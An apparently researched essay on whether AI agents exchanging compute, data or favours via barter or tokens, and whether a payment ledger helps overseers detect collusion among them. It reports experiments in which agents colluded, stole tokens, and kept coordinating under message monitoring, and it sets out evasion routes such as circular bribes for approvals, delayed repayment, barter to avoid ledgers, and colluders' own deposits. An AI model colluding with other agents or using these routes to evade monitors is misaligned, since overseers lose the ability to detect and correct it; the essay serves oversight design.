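None of these accounts describes agents swapping compute, data or favours instead of paying. Anthropic's Project Swap involved barter, but Anthropic set it up as an experiment. The lack of reports is weak evidence that deployed agents don't barter, because companies have much more reason to announce a new payment system than to announce that two of their agents traded favours. Such trades could also happen in private messages that nobody outside the company would see.

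### Agents with the same owner

*Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) gives a small example of allocation by an owner. SoluTerminal, which makes software for running several coding agents at once, found that 57% of its spending on Claude in the first eight days of November went on work that began with a message from another agent. Only about 20% of the spending went on work that people started.

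Some of these messages were requests for shared machine capacity. At the firm, the typical time between a programmer or agent first saving a change and that change joining the main code had risen from 1.1 hours to 13.6. An internal review attributed this partly to agents waiting for others' permission to proceed. On 11 November, SoluTerminal replaced the requests for capacity with a lock, which in software usually means that only one agent at a time can hold a resource.

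The agents had been making requests rather than bartering, so the case can't show how much a shortage of matching wants hinders trade. It does show an alternative to both barter and tokens, which is a lock that lets an agent take capacity without paying or persuading anyone. SoluTerminal said it was too early to measure the effect. The slowdown also had other possible causes, including a disk problem and a day spent filming.

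Agents with a common goal may not need an owner to organise them. In the 2026 case mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents organised themselves during an evaluation and pooled their efforts. Baronchelli calls them "one population with one owner". He mentions no exchange between them, but his account is brief and second-hand, so it is unclear whether they traded anything.

A small test inspired by the incident gave agents more reason to compete. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats told five GPT-5.6 agents to stay alive as long as possible. Each had a limited number of output tokens, the units of text a language model writes, and could take more from a common supply. The tokens were therefore closer to fuel than to money. In one run, the agents first raced to claim the supply but later left each other notes and tried to work together.

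In another run, the agents had to sign their messages in a shared file. They discovered that they could also take tokens directly from one another, which the author had allowed by mistake. Each had started with 2,000 tokens, and one agent took 1,750 from another. Some openly discussed joining forces to rob the rest. The author reports no swaps. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that barter and money both depend on protection against theft, because an agent has little reason to offer something in return for what it can simply take.

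## Would a shared token or ledger make collusion easier to monitor?

A platform that protects agents from theft has to know who owns what, so it already keeps some kind of record. Overseers could use the same record to look for collusion. They would learn more from it if agents paid each other in a token, but a token would also give colluders an easy way to share their gains.

### What overseers would gain

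A common unit makes uneven trades easier to spot. If B gives C a dataset for an hour of compute, an overseer has to value both to tell whether the trade was fair. If B pays C 50 tokens for a summary that usually costs 5, the overseer can ask what the other 45 were for. A ledger also records every payment in one place, whereas traces of barter are scattered across computing logs, file stores and messages.

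Tokens also let overseers require deposits, charge fines, or cap what one agent may pay another in a day. Capping swaps is harder because someone has to decide, for example, how many datasets equal one approval.

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose several parts of such a system. If three agents helped another produce a result, a record would trace the credit back to them. People could oversee the exchange of agents' currency for ordinary money, and some markets might require agents to register, show credentials and accept monitoring. Another 2025 paper led by Tomašev, on "distributional AGI safety", goes further. According to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), it calls for identities that agents can't forge and activity ledgers that nobody can alter. It also proposes smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically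 once its conditions are met.

A ledger is of little use if an agent can come back under a new name. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard Google announced in 2025 for how agents find each other and delegate tasks. The standard now includes signed profiles, which make it harder for one agent to impersonate another. But it covers how messages travel, not whether the deals in them are sound. Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. It is meant to improve bargaining, but overseers could probably check for suspicious deals at the same point.

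### A circle of payments

Suppose A reviews B's work, B reviews C's, and C reviews A's. All three want their faulty work passed, and each pays its reviewer 10 tokens.

| Time | Payment | Service recorded | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | B pays A 10 tokens | None | A approves B's work at 10:03 |
| 10:40 | C pays B 10 tokens | None | B approves C's work at 10:42 |
| 11:15 | A pays C 10 tokens | None | C approves A's work at 11:16 |

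If three agents pass 10 tokens around in a circle, their balances end where they started, so an overseer who checks only balances will notice nothing. The list of payments shows the circle, and that the tokens didn't buy any recorded service.

The agents could have made the same deals as three separate swaps. B would lend A an hour of compute, C would send B a dataset, and A would move C's job up a queue, each in return for an approval. The traces would then be in three different systems, and each transfer would look like ordinary help.

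A circle of payments is weak evidence of collusion by itself. If 50 agents each make one payment a day to another agent chosen at random, a circle of three will form about once every three days. The timing of the approvals is stronger evidence. If one payment in 20 happens to come just before the recipient approves the payer's work, a circle in which all three payments do so would arise by chance about once in 24,000 days. False alarms would be much more common in practice, because real agents don't choose partners at random, and those that work together often have honest reasons both to pay and to review each other. An overseer could still use the pattern to decide which agents to investigate.

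### Colluders can use the ledger too

A token makes bribes and side payments easier, and an open ledger also helps a cartel catch members who cheat. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that collusion depends on detecting secret price cuts. Members who can't see each other's prices have to infer cheating from their own lost sales. The Texas dairies could see each other's prices because school boards announced every bid.

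*Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2018) applies this idea to blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite them. Suppose agents A and B sell the same service at an agreed high price. Both get orders whenever there are buyers, but in 30% of hours there are none. When A gets no orders, it can't tell whether buyers stayed away or B cut its price. If A starts a price war after every hour without orders, it will do so by mistake in 30% of hours, but if it never starts one, B can undercut A without being punished. If A helps keep the shared record, it can see whether B made any sales and punish B only when B has cheated.

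The same technology can also increase competition. As Cong and He explain in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, buyers may avoid a new seller because they can't tell whether it will deliver. A smart contract makes it easier for the newcomer to enter the market by letting it promise that buyers pay only on delivery. Overall, the technology could help or harm buyers. Cong and He suggest separating the sellers who use the record from those who maintain it, or giving regulators a place in the network.

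### What happened when Denmark published concrete prices

In Denmark, publishing the prices that concrete firms charged seems to have helped sellers more than buyers. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied the market for ready-mixed concrete, which firms sold at public list prices with large confidential discounts. In October 1993, the competition authority decided to collect the prices customers actually paid at 18 production sites and publish them firm by firm, hoping that builders would shop around and push prices down.

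Instead, average prices for the two grades it covered rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2%. Firms' prices also moved closer together around the city of Aarhus. The authority stopped publishing at the end of 1996.

Albaek and colleagues considered other causes of the price rise. A shortage is unlikely. Concrete output rose by almost 20% in 1994 as construction recovered from a slump, but it was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell, so it doesn't explain the rise either. Concrete prices also rose much more around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly the whole local market, than in Copenhagen, where they covered about half the sites.

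This case covers one industry in one country, with no matched group of firms whose prices stayed secret, so it can't prove that publication caused the increase. Still, it is a reason not to open a ledger of AI agents' sales to everyone. The concrete firms didn't need side payments to benefit from the information. The authority typically published prices three months late, and that delay wasn't enough of a safeguard. Publishing only market totals would probably be safer, because a seller couldn't use them to identify which rival had cut its price.

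### What payment records can and cannot prove

Investigators have years of experience with public blockchains such as Bitcoin's, where anyone can read every payment. The ledger lists addresses rather than names, but analysts can often group addresses that belong to one user, for instance when several of them jointly fund a payment. They can link the group to a person if the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

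In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which runs a major US fuel pipeline, paid hackers about 75 bitcoins. The Department of Justice announced the next month that investigators had traced the payments on the ledger and seized 63.7 of the bitcoins. To seize them, investigators also needed the private key, the secret code that controls the address where the bitcoins were held.

Users can make tracing harder with mixers, services that pool many people's money and pay it out to new addresses. A platform for AI agents could avoid much of this problem by banning mixers and tying every account to a registered agent. But even a perfect trace shows only where the tokens went. If B pays C for "data cleaning", the ledger doesn't show whether C cleaned any data. An overseer has to check the work itself, and a blockchain doesn't make that easier.

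People also move value through goods instead of payments. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, calls this trade-based money laundering when it is used to disguise the proceeds of crime. For example, an exporter can ship goods worth $100,000 with an invoice for $60,000, which gives the buyer $40,000 of value without a separate payment. Investigators look for prices, quantities or descriptions that don't match the goods. This check is feasible for standard products like compute but much harder for a one-off dataset.

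Authorities generally allow barter. US tax rules count what people receive through barter as income at its fair market value, and require commercial barter exchanges to report their members' trades. An agent platform could similarly record swaps with estimated values, although agents would have an incentive to misstate the values if they supplied the estimates.

A payment ledger would also miss collusion that involves no payment, such as the mutual approvals in Cahyono's experiments or the votes traded for work in Zhang and Shang's.

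### Remedies tested on AI agents

Researchers have tested fines, monitoring of messages and deposits on AI agents. The table gives the main results.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rule only | Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| Monitoring of messages | Average trade price | 90.52 | 86.24 |
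| Monitoring of messages, with pressure to make a profit | Average trade price | 96.26 | 96.16 |
| Deposit worth ten tasks' pay, Gemini-3.1-Pro | Share of agents colluding | 100% | 0% |
| Deposit worth ten tasks' pay, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Share of agents colluding | 100% | 63% |

The first two rows come from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. The agents couldn't message each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product. The researchers ran 90 markets under each set of rules, pairing three models with copies of themselves and with each other.

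A written rule against collusion in the agents' instructions made little difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion score even rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. Under enforced rules, a program monitored output and market shares. It could issue warnings, fine firms 35%, 75% or 100% of their profit for the round, and suspend them. It issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and recorded each action in a log that it could add to but not rewrite.

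Fines deter a firm that cares only about profit if

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of the penalty. If collusion earns 100 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least 400. A ledger can raise p, and a token makes S easier to collect, though overseers can also punish an agent without money by cutting its compute or excluding it.

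The test used the same market features to trigger fines and to score collusion. Agents also received notices each round about what the program monitored and how to regain good standing, so they may have learned to stay under its thresholds. That would still be progress if it kept the market competitive. But the program acted on output and market shares, not on payments between the firms, so its success provides little evidence about what a payment ledger would add.

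In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) monitored messages instead. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade happens when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's price. Five buyers valued each lot at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Sellers could message each other once in each of 30 rounds. In the monitored version, the sellers knew that an AI overseer was reading their messages. If it found strong evidence of collusion, it limited them to five characters per message from then on.

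Monitoring lowered the average price from $90.52 to $86.24, close to the $87.71 average in markets where sellers couldn't send messages. Sellers limited to a few characters still tried to coordinate, for instance by sending an arrow to suggest lower prices. When a message from the company's chief executive threatened to shut down agents that didn't keep their profit margins healthy, average prices rose to about $96 with or without monitoring. Some of that increase may not have been collusion, since the threat gave each seller its own reason to hold out for higher prices. These sellers all ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and newer models may hide their coordination better.

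The deposit scheme depends most directly on a token. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten agents sharing physical tasks. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent in a colluding group can report the others before they carry out their plan, and it collects their deposits if the report is right. To report them, it must put down a second deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't behave as it predicted. With a deposit of 1,000 and three colluders, correctly reporting the other two pays 2,000.

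When the models' outputs had the least randomness, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. Without the reward for reporting, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time, even with a deposit of 4,000 at risk. When agents couldn't report anonymously, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

Liu and colleagues' proof requires a deposit much larger than 1,000. It must be at least half the number of tasks times the profit per task. The simulation had 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each, so if half of each payment were profit, the deposit would have to be at least 25,000. The proof compares the reward for reporting with everything a colluder earns, not just the extra it earns by colluding, so a smaller deposit may work, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The runs that measured how well the group completed its tasks are even weaker evidence, because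 the researchers decided in advance that one colluder would report the others.

Colluders can use deposits too. A group of three could require each member to deposit more than 2,000, which it would lose if it reported the others. Liu and colleagues propose hiding who made the report, partly by sending the reward through mixers or similar tools. That can't work in a group of two, because the agent that didn't report knows who did. Smart contracts could hold the colluders' deposits without a trusted middleman. *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) classifies the forms this kind of collusion could take. However, if overseers could see every contract, a large deposit with no obvious business purpose would be a warning sign.

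Rewards and fines also affect AI agents less predictably than theory suggests. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, and another did so in only one. Fines may also fail to stop collusion that has already formed. Among Cahyono's agents, a penalty had no significant effect on such collusion unless a message explained the penalty.

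None of these studies compared oversight of the same agents with and without a record of their transfers. They show that some forms of monitoring and punishment can reduce collusion, but not that a token or payment ledger would.

### Four designs compared

The designs differ in who can see what, and in whether colluders can pay each other.

| Design | What other agents see | What overseers see | Can colluders pay each other in tokens? |
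| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barter, unlogged | Only their own deals | Whatever they find in messages and scattered system logs | No |
| Barter, logged by the platform | Only their own deals | Transfers and approvals, but no prices | No |
| Token, ledger open to all | Every payment | Every payment | Yes |
| Token, ledger open only to overseers | Only their own payments | Every payment | Yes |

The open ledger seems the worst choice where agents compete as sellers, because it lets them monitor one another's sales as well as pay one another. But it also lets outsiders check the overseers' work, which matters if the overseers might be careless or corrupt. If only overseers can read the ledger, cartel members can't use it to see one another's sales, but they can still pay one another.

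Whether a token is worth that risk depends on how much collusion it adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents bartering without a log attempt 100 collusive schemes and overseers catch 20, leaving 80 undetected. If a token doubled the attempts to 200, overseers would have to catch 120, or 60%, to keep the undetected number at 80. Logging swaps without adding a token gives colluders no new means of payment, so any rise in the detection rate should be a gain. The example leaves out deterrence, since a higher risk of getting caught would put some agents off trying.

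A payment ledger is best at exposing bribes, many of which would have been impossible without the token. It reveals much less about agents that copy one another's cheating or follow a shared incentive, and those agents could collude without a token anyway. The ledger reduces collusion overall only if it exposes schemes that agents would otherwise have arranged through barter, and colluders who know about the ledger have good reason to keep using barter.

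But if a token were so convenient that honest agents used it for nearly everything, swaps would become rare, and a dataset transferred without payment would stand out. This is probably the best argument that a token would aid monitoring. The argument is weaker for agents trained to be helpful, because they may give things away for honest reasons.

### Recording swaps without creating money

Logging the transfers could provide much of the benefit without a token, especially for catching false approvals. A reviewer should never accept anything in return for an approval, so an overseer only needs to see that B lent A compute and that A approved B's work just afterwards, not what the compute was worth. Prices matter more when agents hide a bribe by overpaying for a real service.

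The log would have to cover approvals, votes and task assignments as well as compute and data, since one side of a corrupt swap is often a decision. Most of these already pass through the platform's software, so recording them should add little overhead.

Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose each of 50 agents makes ten transfers a day, at random times and to random recipients among the others. An overseer who looks for transfers from B to A in the ten minutes before A approves B's work has about a 0.14% chance of finding an innocent one. If the overseer looks back over a week, to catch favours that agents repay later, the chance is 76%. Agents that wait a few days could therefore hide most of their favours among ordinary transfers. A token ledger has a similar weakness, except that a payment with no recorded service looks odd whenever it happens.

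The log must also not become money. If all the agents could read it, they could use it as a record of who deserves help, which in Kocherlakota's theory can do everything that money can. So only overseers should be able to read it. The platform also shouldn't issue signed receipts that an agent could show to others, because file-sharers used such receipts to pass credit through a middleman. The agents might still sign receipts for each other, so overseers would have to look for those in the agents' messages. Overseers could also watch for compute that passes through several agents before anyone uses it, a sign that it has become a medium of exchange.

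This is easiest when one company runs the platform and owns the agents. When agents belong to different firms, there may be no overseer that all the firms trust. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also note that privacy and legal constraints can prevent firms from pooling their logs. Two agents could then carry out half of a swap on one firm's system and half on another's, and neither firm would see the whole deal.
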